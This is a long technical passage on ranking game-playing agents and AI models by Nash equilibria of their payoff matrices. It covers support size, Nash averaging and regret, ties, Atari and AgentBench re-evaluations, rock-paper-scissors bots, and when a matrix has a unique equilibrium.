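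Two divisions have the same mass, but against these players one would have won about three quarters of its matches and the other less than a third. The equilibrium mixture would have had an average payoff of exactly 0, because it breaks even against each of the three divisions and therefore against any combination of them. If an evaluator knows which opponents an agent will meet, the payoffs against those opponents are a better guide than the masses.

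### A safe mixture with unsafe members

An equilibrium's guarantee applies only to the mixture as a whole. In rock-paper-scissors, always-rock is in the support of the even mixture but loses every match to always-paper. Similarly, Zen has a mass of 25% but loses every game to the move-proposing variant.

The mixture is safe because the opponent does not know which policy the player will draw. An opponent who expects rock can play paper, but if the player draws again before each match, paper meets rock only a third of the time and loses to scissors just as often. The player loses this protection if it always plays the same policy or if the opponent learns the draw in advance.

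The agent with the largest mass is not necessarily the safest choice. Suppose that agent 1 beats agent 2 in 55% of games, agent 2 always beats agent 3, and agent 3 beats agent 1 in 95% of games. The margins are 0.1, 1 and 0.9, so the masses are 50% for agent 1, 45% for agent 2 and 5% for agent 3. Yet agent 1 loses almost every game against agent 3 and wins only 30% of its games averaged over its two opponents. Agent 2 is a safer choice because it loses at most 55% of its games against either opponent and wins 72.5% on average.

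A policy in the support can also lose to one outside it. The hypothetical fourth Go program from the previous section has no mass on the 2*w* − 1 scale, but it wins 60% of its games against the position-judging variant, which has the largest mass.

Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator can deploy. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, the payoffs are people's preferences between language models' answers to a given prompt. A service that chooses a model for each prompt could deploy the whole mixture by drawing a model from it at random each time. On average, people would not prefer the answers from any other way of choosing among those models. A company that has to ship a single model has no such assurance if it picks one from the support, because people may prefer another model's answers.

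### A specialist that loses to almost everyone

An example pool has twelve policies: A, ten copies of a policy B, and a specialist X. A always beats B, B always beats X, and X always beats A. The copies of B draw with one another.

Since the clones are interchangeable, the equilibrium treats them as one agent in a three-way cycle. All the margins are 1, so A has a mass of 1/3, X has 1/3 and the ten copies of B share the remaining 1/3. (They can share it in any proportions, which is one way in which a matrix can have several equilibria.)

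| Policy | Pairings won | Pairings drawn | Pairings lost | Average payoff | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | +0.82 | 1/3 |
| Each copy of B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1/30 if shared equally |
| X | 1 | 0 | 10 | −0.82 | 1/3 |

X loses 10 of its 11 pairings and has the same mass as A, which wins 10 of 11. X is in the support because it is the only policy that beats A. Without X, A would beat every other policy and have all the mass.

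X needs only a slight edge over A. Suppose it wins 51% of their games and still loses every game to the copies of B. The margins are then 1 for A over B, 1 for B over X and 0.02 for X over A. The formula gives A and X 49.5% each and leaves 1% for the copies of B combined. X has almost half the mass even though it wins fewer than 5% of its games across the pool.

One could object that the example counts one loss ten times. That objection is fair if the clones are copies that an evaluator happened to save from the same training run. If we count the loss once, X wins one match out of two, and its record is no worse than A's or B's. But if the clones stand for ten separate opponents that X will actually meet, all ten losses matter, and the mass does not reflect them.

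Specialists like X also arise in practice. When DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, it included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training an agent only to beat a given set of opponents can produce a very weak agent that meets this goal but is highly exploitable. Such an agent is useful for testing the opponents it can beat, and it may have a large mass in the equilibrium only because it beats them.

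### How many policies are in the support

If match results are random and no policy tends to be stronger than any other, the support contains half the pool on average, for any pool of two or more policies. This follows from an exact result by Brandl. In a pool of *n* policies, every group with an odd number of members has probability 2^−(n−1) of being the support, and every group with an even number has probability 0.

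The proof starts from the fact that an antisymmetric matrix of odd size has determinant 0. Some list of weights, not all 0, therefore makes every policy's weighted payoff 0. In a random matrix, this list is unique up to scaling. If all the weights have the same sign, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium that includes every policy.

If we reverse the results of a group of policies against all the others, the group's weights change sign. The reversed matrix is just as likely as the original, so all 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely. The support is the whole pool only when the weights are all positive or all negative, which has probability 2/2^n, or 2^−(n−1).

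For a smaller group with an odd number *k* of members, the same argument gives a probability of 2^−(k−1) that some mixture of all its members balances within the group. Each of the other n − k policies must also lose to that mixture, which happens with probability 1/2 for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives 2^−(n−1) again for every odd k. A group of even size almost never has weights that balance it, because a random antisymmetric matrix of even size almost never has determinant 0.

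With three policies, the result gives a 3/4 chance that one policy beats the other two and a 1/4 chance of a cycle. With ten policies, the chance that the equilibrium puts all its probability on one policy is 10/512, or about 2%. With 50, the support usually has between 18 and 32 policies.

Brandl assumes only that such reversals leave the probabilities unchanged and that the equilibrium is almost always unique. Both conditions hold for payoffs drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and for tournaments in which one coin toss per pair decides who wins all their matches. Fisher and Reeves had solved the tournament case in 1995.

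Supports are also large in random games where each player has a separate pool of policies, as the fugitive and the detectives do in Scotland Yard. Brandl cites a 2004 proof by Jonasson that about half of each player's policies are in the support when the pools are large. For another type of random matrix, *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) proves that at least a twentieth of the n policies are in the support, except with a probability of at most 2^(−0.3n), which is about one in a billion for 100 policies.

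In a random game, then, the support excludes only half the policies on average. Real games are different because some policies do better than others against almost every opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues measured this for small versions of Go, Hex and other board games. For each game they created 2,000 programs that searched to different depths or ran different numbers of simulated games, including some that tried to lose. Removing programs with identical results left an average of about 1,000 per game. They then found the support of the equilibrium, removed its members, solved the game for the remaining programs and repeated this until none were left.

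The groups they removed were small at the top, largest among programs of middling strength and small again at the bottom, which is the spinning-top shape in the paper's title. The first group is the equilibrium support of the whole pool, so the support was small in these games, although it had more than one member on a 3-by-3 Go board. A population of 900 AlphaStar agents showed the same shape, but the authors caution that this partly reflects how those agents were trained. Sanjaya and colleagues found the same pattern in human chess, where no group was much larger than 50 and the largest were at ratings between 1300 and 1700.

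The pattern did not hold in a version of Blotto with ten troops and five battlefields, where the groups kept growing towards the top. Czarnecki and colleagues counted each ordering of the troops as a separate strategy, and a strong player has to randomise over the orderings because any predictable one can be beaten.

However, the share of the pool in the support depends on the pool as well as the game. Adding 1,000 programs to a pool of 1,000 would halve that share without changing the support if the new programs lost to all the original ones. When there were several equilibria, the authors chose the most evenly spread one, which they note can make the top groups larger than necessary.

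Splitting the matrix into a transitive part and a cyclic part shows when to expect a small support of strong policies. Let *m* be the size of the largest entry in the cyclic part. The cyclic part can shift a comparison between two policies by at most 2*m*. If policy *x*'s rating exceeds policy *y*'s by more than that, *x* does better than *y* against every opponent, so *y* is outside the support. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a version of this for games that combine a strength for each policy with random variation between pairings.

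If no cyclic entry exceeds 0.05 on the 2*w* − 1 scale, every member's rating is within 0.1 of the best in the pool, or 5 percentage points of average win rate. The cyclic entries in the Go cycle are 0.53, so the same rule would allow a gap of 53 percentage points.

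## Turning the equilibrium into a ranking

To rank policies from an equilibrium, an evaluator can score each policy by the mass the equilibrium assigns it or by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture. Scoring by mass ties all the policies with zero mass at the bottom, and scoring by payoff ties all the policies with positive mass at the top.

### Scoring by mass and scoring by payoff

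In the three-policy matrix used earlier, A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.1. Adding two policies, D and E, is enough to show the difference. D wins 90% of its games against B but only 40% against each of A and C. E wins 25% of its games against each of the other four. The payoffs on the 2*w* − 1 scale are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
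| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The old equilibrium gave A and C 4/9 each and B 1/9. D's payoff against it is −0.2 × 4/9 + 0.8 × 1/9 − 0.2 × 4/9, or about −0.09, and E's is −0.5. Both payoffs are negative, so the equilibrium stays the same and D and E each have a mass of 0.

| Policy | Average payoff against the other four | Mass | Payoff against the equilibrium |
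|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | 44% | 0 |
| B | −0.08 | 11% | 0 |
| C | +0.10 | 44% | 0 |
| D | +0.23 | 0% | −0.09 |
| E | −0.50 | 0% | −0.50 |

Ranking by equilibrium mass ties D and E, although D is a far better player. Ranking by payoff against the equilibrium separates them but ties A, B and C. Both methods place B above D, even though D wins 90% of its games against B and has the second-best average in the pool. D's strength is beating B, which has only one ninth of the equilibrium mass.

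A policy's mass can also fall when the policy improves, as the three-agent cycles showed, so the main rating methods use the payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues call their version the Nash average. Some matrices have several equilibria, so they use the one that spreads probability most evenly, the maximum-entropy equilibrium. If p_j is the mass it gives to policy *j*, the Nash average of policy *i* is

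n_i = Σ_j a_ij·p_j.

They use log-odds for the payoffs a_ij, but the definition is the same on either scale.

### Equilibrium regret

The idea of scoring agents against an equilibrium is older than Nash averaging. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, ranked trading programs by how much a player would gain or lose by switching from the equilibrium mixture to each program. Li and Wellman call the size of the loss NE-regret, or equilibrium regret. Write u(π, σ) for the payoff of policy π when all other players use the equilibrium mixture σ. The regret of π is then

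u(σ, σ) − u(π, σ).

In a symmetric zero-sum meta-game, the equilibrium σ has a payoff of u(σ, σ) = 0 against itself, so the regret of a policy π is −u(π, σ). If σ is the maximum-entropy equilibrium, this regret is the Nash average with its sign reversed, so ranking from lowest regret to highest gives the same order as ranking from highest Nash average to lowest. For example, D has a Nash average of −0.09 and a regret of 0.09. In general-sum games, u(σ, σ) need not be 0 and can differ between equilibria.

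Jordan and colleagues applied their method to an annual tournament in which six programs ran competing computer manufacturers for a simulated year. A program's profit depends on which others are in the market, so they used an equilibrium among the 2006 programs as a standard set of competitors and measured eleven programs from 2005 and 2006 against it.

| Program | Gain from switching to it, in millions of dollars | Average profit in that year's final |
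|---|---|---|
| TacTex 2006 | 0 | 5.85 |
| PhantAgent 2006 | 0 | 4.15 |
| Deep Maize 2006, semi-final version | 0 | – |
| Mertacor 2005 | −0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deep Maize 2006, final version | −0.95 | 3.58 |
| TacTex 2005 | −5.96 | 4.74 |

Two of these results differ sharply from the tournament's. The Deep Maize team changed its program between the semi-final and the final, and the analysis suggests that the earlier version was better. TacTex 2005 had the highest average profit in its final but ranked last of the eleven here.

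The test conditions partly explain TacTex's fall. The rules had changed slightly by 2006, and the test version, unlike the tournament version, could not carry lessons from one game to the next. To save computing time, the researchers also assigned programs to pairs of manufacturers, so every switch put two copies of a program into the market. Most programs did badly in markets full of their own copies. A program with a low score therefore does badly in this market under these conditions, but it may still be a good choice for a different tournament.

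### Ties at the top

Every policy in the support earns exactly 0 against the equilibrium, so its Nash average and regret are both 0. If the support contains 30 policies, the ranking has 30 joint winners. Running more matches does not help, because the tie follows from the definition of an equilibrium. The score separates only the policies outside the support, which an evaluator is less likely to want.

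A policy outside the support can also be among the joint winners. Suppose A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and A and C draw. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives A and C a probability of 1/2 each.

| Policy | Results | Mass | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beats B, draws with C | 50% | 0 |
| B | Beats C, loses to A | 0% | (−0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0 |
| C | Draws with A, loses to B | 50% | 0 |

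B has no mass but ties for first on Nash average. C wins neither of its pairings, and A does at least as well as C against every opponent, yet C has the same Nash average as A and half of the total mass. An evaluator who had to choose one policy from this table would choose A, but neither equilibrium score ranks A above C.

One response is to report the support as a set of winners and leave its members unranked. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* does this when it tests its estimates, measuring how exploitable the estimated mixture is and how accurately the method recovers the true support. The tests cover language models and five simulated driving agents under 256 different reward settings. The method did better on both measures than alternatives that impose a single order on the agents. These results do not help a user who needs to pick one agent from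 the support.

### Atari games and the human tie

Nash averaging also works for agents that take tests instead of playing each other. One player chooses an agent and the other chooses a task. The first player receives the agent's score on the task and the second receives its negative, so the second player looks for tasks on which the agents do badly. An agent's rating is its average score when tasks are weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. All agents in the support have the same rating, the value of the game, which need not be 0 here.

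In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues used this method to re-evaluate published results on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games. They compared 20 agents on 54 games. The agents included learning programs such as DQN and Rainbow, a human baseline, a player that pressed buttons at random and one that did nothing. Points in different games are not comparable, so the researchers rescaled each game's scores to between 0 and 1. The human baseline tied for first place with the best programs.

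The researchers concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited current programs and too few that tested specifically human skills. The equilibrium corrected for this by giving more weight to games that were hard for programs. This finding applies to the programs of 2018. By 2020, the paper introducing a later program, Agent57, was titled *Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*.

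A small example shows how such a tie can come about. Suppose there are ten games. A program scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, while a human scores 0.5 on the nine and 1 on the tenth. The program's plain average is 0.9 and the human's is 0.55. In equilibrium, the task player chooses the tenth game with probability 1/3, which gives these ratings:

- Program: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3
- Human: 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3

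The two are tied, although the program does better in nine of the ten games. They would still be tied if the collection had 99 games like those nine. Ignoring the extra games is a strength if they test the same skill again, but a weakness if a user cares about all of them.

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object that the method lets an adversary choose the tasks. They applied the method to eight programs and 54 Atari games, then added a human and a random player.

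| Pool | Tied for first | Games with positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | A3C, distributional DQN, dueling network, Rainbow | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% |
| The same eight, a human and a random player | A3C, distributional DQN, human, Rainbow | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Each equilibrium gave weight to only four of the 54 games, and Breakout was the only game in both sets. Rainbow did better than each of the other seven programs in a majority of games, but it tied with three of them in the ranking. The dueling network was no longer tied for first after the two new players joined, though no program's play had changed.

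Rescaling may account for some of this change, because a new player can set a new highest or lowest score for a game. Without rescaling, the result would be worse, because the task player would always choose Skiing, where every program scored below −10,000.

The same researchers found a similar effect in AgentBench, a 2023 test of 25 language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. The equilibrium gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight, which left GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

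The objection is strongest for tests of this kind because no real opponent is choosing the tasks. A poker opponent may well pick whichever strategy a player handles worst, but nobody picks Atari games to exploit a program's weaknesses. A worst-case weighting therefore needs another justification. One possible justification is that nobody knows which tasks will matter later and the user wants a guarantee that covers all of them. A user who does know would do better to weight the tasks directly.

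Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that the choice of agents determines which games count, and vice versa, so they recommend a diverse pool of both. They also say that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

### An evaluator for drone volleyball

Zhang and colleagues used the equilibrium of their ten-policy pool to check whether the last stage of their training method had helped. Their drones first learned individual skills such as serving and passing. In stage II, the drones learned team tactics while these skills stayed fixed, and in stage III they refined both together. The policies from stage III won 71.5% of their games against those from stage II.

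A direct match cannot rule out a cycle, in which stage III beats stage II but does worse than stage II against other policies. The researchers therefore also tested both stages against the equilibrium of a pool of ten policies. Four came from rival self-play methods, one from each, and six came from the researchers' own method, three from stage II and three from stage III. The equilibrium gave three policies probabilities of 56%, 37% and 7% and the other seven zero, so those seven had no influence on the test.

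| | Win rate against the equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|
| Stage II | 31.4% |
| Stage III | 47.6% |

This is good evidence that stage III improved on stage II, since it agrees with the direct match. It is weaker evidence of general strength, because the pool consisted mostly of the method's own policies. The finished system won about 86% of its games against the four rival methods, so most of the equilibrium's mass probably belongs to stage II and stage III policies. If so, the test mainly measures how well the new policies do against others trained by the same method. The pool also left out the strongest outside opponent, a hand-written program that won 29% of its games against the finished system.

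Zhang and colleagues interpret stage III's 47.6% win rate against the equilibrium mixture as a sign that it plays close to the equilibrium of the sampled policies. But a policy can score 50% against an equilibrium mixture and still be easy to beat, as always playing rock is in rock-paper-scissors. The mixture in the paper has only a small advantage over stage III, but an opponent trained to beat stage III might have a much larger one.

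### What safe play earns against weak opponents

Ranking policies by any of these scores requires assuming that an equilibrium mixture is the right opponent to measure against. In rock-paper-scissors, scores against that opponent don't separate good players from bad ones, because every policy averages 0 against random play. Greenberg, the bot that won the second competition described earlier, would get the same score as always-rock. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, since many bad plays in poker lose money even against an equilibrium opponent. But these scores still don't measure how well a policy takes advantage of mistakes, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't make any.

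The benchmark that Lanctot and colleagues built from those competitions measures this ability separately. It has 43 bots, of which 25 are competition entries and 18 are seed bots, some of them deliberately weak. Each policy gets two scores. Population return is its average margin, in points per 1,000-round match, against a bot drawn at random from the 43. Exploitability within the pool is the average margin by which it loses to whichever of the 43 bots beats it by the most.

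The bots' population returns range from −648 to 288, and their exploitability ranges from 1.2 for a bot that plays at random to 1,000 for several that lose every round to some opponent. The random bot's measured exploitability is slightly above its true value of 0 because the benchmark takes the largest of many noisy averages.

The researchers also tested several kinds of learning agent. They subtracted exploitability from population return to get a combined score, which gives a point of each equal weight.

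| Player | Population return | Exploitability within the pool | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Always-rock | −610.2 | 1,000 | −1,610.2 |

(The paper prints a combined score of +8.1 for Q-learning, having added the two numbers instead of subtracting.)

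Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained against a copy of itself and based each move on the previous ten rounds. It became hard to exploit but won nothing from the weaker bots. R-NaD, a method designed to approach an equilibrium, had a similar result, losing by an average of 5 to 10 points with an exploitability of 20 to 40. Both were far less exploitable than most of the competition bots, whose average exploitability was 316.

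The more successful agents adapted to their opponents. The regret minimiser shifts during a match towards whichever simple responses would have worked best so far, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Chinchilla is a language model that was not trained to play this game. The researchers gave it the history of the match, asked it to predict the opponent's next move and played whatever would beat the prediction.

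PopRL trained against another copy of itself and against the same 43 bots used to test it, while also learning to identify which bot it was facing. In a related experiment, a learner trained against all the bots averaged about 220 points. When the researchers trained it against 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, the average fell to between 120 and 130. Even after training against its test opponents, PopRL had a lower combined score than Greenberg and Iocainebot, both written more than 20 years earlier.

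A bot that wins more is not always harder to exploit. Phasenbott, another competition bot, averaged 232 points across the population but lost by 112 to its toughest opponent. Greenberg did well on both measures, so a bot can have a strong record against weak players and still be hard to exploit.

### When safety is worth the cost

The usual defence of equilibrium scoring is that opponents learn. A player who always chooses rock against someone who favours scissors will do well only until the opponent notices. Li and Wellman argue that results against obviously flawed opponents deserve little weight because a player is less likely to meet them in practice. But when an evaluator has reason to expect particular flaws, they recommend measuring performance against opponents with those flaws.

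Their negotiation experiments offer some support for this view. The same four training methods had the lowest regret, in the same order, in both versions of the game. The ranking by average payoff against the whole pool was less stable. In the version with no penalty for delay, one method that combined self-play with look-ahead search came third by average payoff but only eighth by regret. Li and Wellman attribute such differences to easy wins against weak methods. But two versions of one game are a small sample, and a stable ranking may not be the one a user needs.

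The cost of playing safe also has a simple formula. In Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, the most that an equilibrium player can give up against a fixed opponent σ_opp is

g*(σ_opp) = max_σ u(σ, σ_opp) − v,

where *v* is the value of the game. The first term is what a best response to this opponent would earn. The difference is the opponent's own exploitability, so safe play costs the most against the weakest opponents. Against the player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, it costs 0.4 points a round, or 400 in a 1,000-round match.

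The benchmark's 43 bots can lose by an average of at least 420 points a match, because learning agents trained against each bot beat it by that margin. Greenberg earns 288 of those points, even though it has to work out its opponent's habits during the match.

Trying to win these points carries a risk. Always-rock earns the full 0.4 points a round against the 20/20/60 player but could lose 1 point a round if the opponent switched to paper. A player who chose rock in a quarter of rounds and picked evenly among the three moves in the rest would earn 0.1 points a round and lose at most 0.25, which cuts both the gain and the risk to a quarter.

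Li and Huang found a better trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. They computed a strategy against an opponent assumed to follow a predicted pattern half the time and to be free to play anything otherwise. Against one strongly flawed opponent, this strategy earned 46% as much as a best response would have and was only 6% as exploitable.

Their agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and looks for habits in the opponent's play that differ clearly from equilibrium. Before it uses a new strategy, it computes how much a perfect opponent could win against it and rejects it if that amount exceeds a limit set by the user. A wrong guess about the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss beyond the limit. The strategies stayed within their computed loss bounds in all 36,000 test hands across three small games. The check requires an exact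 best response to the complete strategy, which is infeasible to compute in games the size of Go or full-scale poker.

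## When one payoff matrix has several equilibria

The Nash average and equilibrium regret both score a policy against an equilibrium mixture, and some payoff matrices have infinitely many such mixtures. In a two-player zero-sum meta-game, the best policies score 0 whichever mixture the evaluator uses, but the choice can change the order of the other policies.

### A tie between the two best policies

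Ties arise easily in games that end in draws. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw with each other, but one may be better at exploiting a particular weak player's mistakes. The following pool has the same structure. A and B are evenly matched, and both beat C and D, which are also evenly matched. The payoffs are log-odds, so 1 means a win rate of 73%, 1.2 means 77% and 3 means 95%.

| | A | B | C | D |
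|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| C | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −3 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Any mixture of A and B earns 0 against A and B and more than 0 against C and D, so every such mixture is an equilibrium. If A has probability p_A in the mixture, C scores −3 + 2·p_A against it and D scores −1.2 − 1.8·p_A.

| Equilibrium | Score of A and B | Score of C | Score of D |
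|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| A and B, half each | 0 | −2 | −2.1 |
| Always B | 0 | −3 | −1.2 |

C ranks above D if A's probability is more than 9/19 (about 47%) and below D if it is less. The match results are the same in every row of the table.

Clones have a similar effect because their total probability can be split among them in any proportion, as with the ten copies of B in the earlier twelve-policy pool.

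### What the equilibria have in common

An equilibrium mixture p earns at least 0 against every policy in the pool. If another mixture q does too, so does any weighted average of p and q, which is therefore also an equilibrium. The set of equilibrium mixtures is thus convex, and a zero-sum meta-game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

The equilibria are also interchangeable. If one player uses p and the other uses q, each is guaranteed at least 0, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, both get exactly 0. Neither can do better by switching, so the players don't need to agree on an equilibrium. In a general-sum game, a mismatch can leave players worse off.

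A policy in the support of one equilibrium scores 0 against every equilibrium. If p and q are equilibria, no policy earns more than 0 against q, and the mixture p earns exactly 0 against it, so every policy in p's support must also earn exactly 0 against q.

The same reasoning applies when agents play against tasks. In their Atari study, Balduzzi and colleagues used whichever equilibrium their linear-programming solver returned, and the human baseline had positive probability in it. The human would therefore have tied for first in any other equilibrium of the same data, though lower-ranked agents might have scored differently.

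De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000) apply the same equilibrium to voting in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*. They note that it may not be unique when ties are possible, and that other researchers have used the largest possible support, called the essential set. In the example above, the essential set is A and B.

### Several equilibria without a tie

Equilibria of the same matrix can have different supports even when no pairing is a draw. Among the four policies below, the stronger policy in each pairing has a win rate *w* of 60%, 70% or 80%, which is a margin of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 on the 2*w* − 1 scale.

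| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| X | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Y | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

W, Y and Z form a cycle, with equilibrium masses of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X earns 0 against this mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole pool. X, Y and Z form another cycle, with equilibrium masses of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. W earns 0 against that mixture, which is therefore also an equilibrium of the whole pool. Every mixture on the line between the two is an equilibrium as well, and the midpoint gives each policy a mass of 1/4.

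An evaluator could therefore report W as the policy with the largest mass or leave it out of the support. All four policies score 0 in every case, so the choice of equilibrium changes only the masses and the support.

### When there is only one equilibrium

Some kinds of matrix always have a single equilibrium. *The bipartisan set of a tournament game* (Laslier, Laffond and Le Breton, 1993) proved this for matrices that record only who won each pairing, as +1 or −1, with no ties. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) extended the result to any matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all odd integers. *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Le Breton, 2005) replaced oddness with a weaker condition on the entries' remainders after division.

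The reason why odd numbers matter is that several equilibria can exist only if some even-sized group of policies has a payoff table with determinant 0. Brandl proves this in a few steps:

1. Start from one of several equilibria and move in a straight line through the set until its edge. At the edge, either a member's mass has just fallen to 0 or an outsider's payoff has just risen to 0. In both cases, some policy *x* outside the support earns exactly 0.
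2. Let S be the support of this edge mixture. Every policy in S earns 0 against it, and so does *x*. The payoff table for S therefore has determinant 0, and so does the table for S together with *x*.
3. These two groups differ in size by one, so one of them has an even number of policies.

The determinant of an antisymmetric table of even size is the square of a sum of products of its entries. For two policies, the sum is just a_12. For four policies, it is

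a_12·a_34 − a_13·a_24 + a_14·a_23.

The sum always has an odd number of terms (1 for two policies, 3 for four, 15 for six and 105 for eight). If all the entries are odd integers, each term is odd, and an odd number of odd terms cannot add up to 0. In that case, no even-sized group has determinant 0, so there is only one equilibrium. In the W, X, Y, Z example, however, the sum is 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.16 = 0.

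An evaluator planning a round robin for a game without draws can use this by choosing an odd number of games per pairing, which makes wins minus losses odd in every cell. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) states that the result also covers win rates that are fractions with odd denominators, so the number of games can vary between pairings as long as it is always odd. But an evaluator who wants each policy to play exactly half its games from each seat needs an even number. The theorem doesn't cover log-odds, which are not whole numbers.

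After solving a matrix, an evaluator can look for two signs that other equilibria exist. One is an even number of policies in the support, because Brandl proves that a unique equilibrium always has an odd number. The other is a policy outside the support that earns exactly 0 against the equilibrium. Either sign is proof, but a matrix with several equilibria may show neither. For example, if three equally matched policies beat everyone else, a solver may return an equal mixture of the three. That support has an odd number of policies and every policy outside it earns less than 0, but any other mixture of the three is also an equilibrium.

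### How random errors hide a tie

Almost any matrix estimated from noisy matches has a single equilibrium, because several can exist only if a determinant is exactly 0. Brandl proves that the probability of several equilibria is 0 when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

Win rates from a finite number of games take discrete values, so exact ties can still occur, but they are uncommon. If two policies are evenly matched and never draw, 500 games between them will end 250–250 about 3.6% of the time.

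Suppose the evaluator in the first example plays 501 games between A and B, and A wins 251 of them. A then appears to beat every other policy, so the equilibrium puts all its mass on A, and C scores −1 and D scores −3. If B had won one more of those games, the equilibrium would have put all its mass on B, and C would have scored −3 and D −1.2. The result of a single game between A and B can therefore reverse the ranking of C and D.

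The software correctly reports a unique equilibrium in both cases, but the uniqueness comes from sampling error. Playing more games doesn't help if the two policies really are equal, because one of them will almost always be slightly ahead. To detect the tie, an evaluator has to check whether chance could explain A's lead over B.

### The maximum-entropy rule

Balduzzi and colleagues pick one equilibrium from the set by choosing the mixture with the highest entropy,

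H(p) = −Σ_i p_i·log p_i,

where a policy with probability 0 contributes 0. Entropy is 0 when one policy has all the probability and highest when all policies have equal shares. The researchers describe the result as "maximally indifferent" between players with the same empirical performance.

This rule selects exactly one mixture. The set of equilibrium mixtures is closed and bounded and entropy is continuous, so at least one mixture in the set has the highest entropy. Entropy is also strictly concave, which means that the midpoint between two different mixtures has more entropy than the average of the two. If two equilibria shared the highest entropy, their midpoint would also be an equilibrium, because the set is convex, and it would have even higher entropy, which is a contradiction.

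In the A, B, C, D example, the rule gives A and B half the mass each. In the W, X, Y, Z example, it gives each policy a quarter. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the rule gives every policy the same mass if and only if the matrix is purely cyclic, as the W, X, Y, Z matrix is. If the matrix is purely transitive, the rule divides the mass equally among the policies that share the highest rating.

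The rule also gives positive probability to every policy that has positive probability in at least one equilibrium, so its support is the essential set. If an equilibrium left out such a policy, moving slightly towards an equilibrium that includes it would increase entropy, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as a policy's probability leaves 0.

### A clone in a cycle

The main advantage claimed for Nash averaging is that adding copies of a policy is not supposed to affect it. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, or a 99% win rate. They then add a copy of C.

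| Policy | Average log-odds before | Average log-odds after | Mass before | Mass after | Nash average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | – | 0 | – | 1/6 | 0 |

The copy raises B's plain average above A's, just as a clone raised B's Elo rating in the earlier example. In equilibrium, A and B keep their probabilities, and the maximum-entropy rule splits C's probability of one third equally between C and its copy. Every policy still has a Nash average of 0.

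The equal split would rarely appear in measured data, since a unique equilibrium gives mass to an odd number of policies and this one gives mass to four. If C won slightly more than half of its games against its copy, and the other results matched exactly, C would have the whole third of the mass and the copy would have none. This error would not harm the ratings, because the copy's score would be only slightly below 0 and opponents do equally well against either version.

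### Clones that change the ranking

Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that adding a copy of any policy leaves the Nash averages unchanged. Policies A, B, C and D provide a counterexample. Before any copying, A and B each have mass 1/2, so C's Nash average is (−1 − 3)/2 = −2.0 and D's is (−3 − 1.2)/2 = −2.1.

Now add a copy of B. It draws with A and B, beats C by 3 and beats D by 1.2. Every mixture of A, B and the copy is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest entropy gives each of them 1/3. The new Nash averages are

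- C: (−1 − 3 − 3)/3 = −2.33
- D: (−3 − 1.2 − 1.2)/3 = −1.8

D now ranks above C, although the copy added no information about either of them. The theorem would require A to keep its half, with a quarter each for B and its copy. That mixture is an equilibrium, but the rule selects the even three-way mixture because its entropy is higher, at 1.585 bits rather than 1.5.

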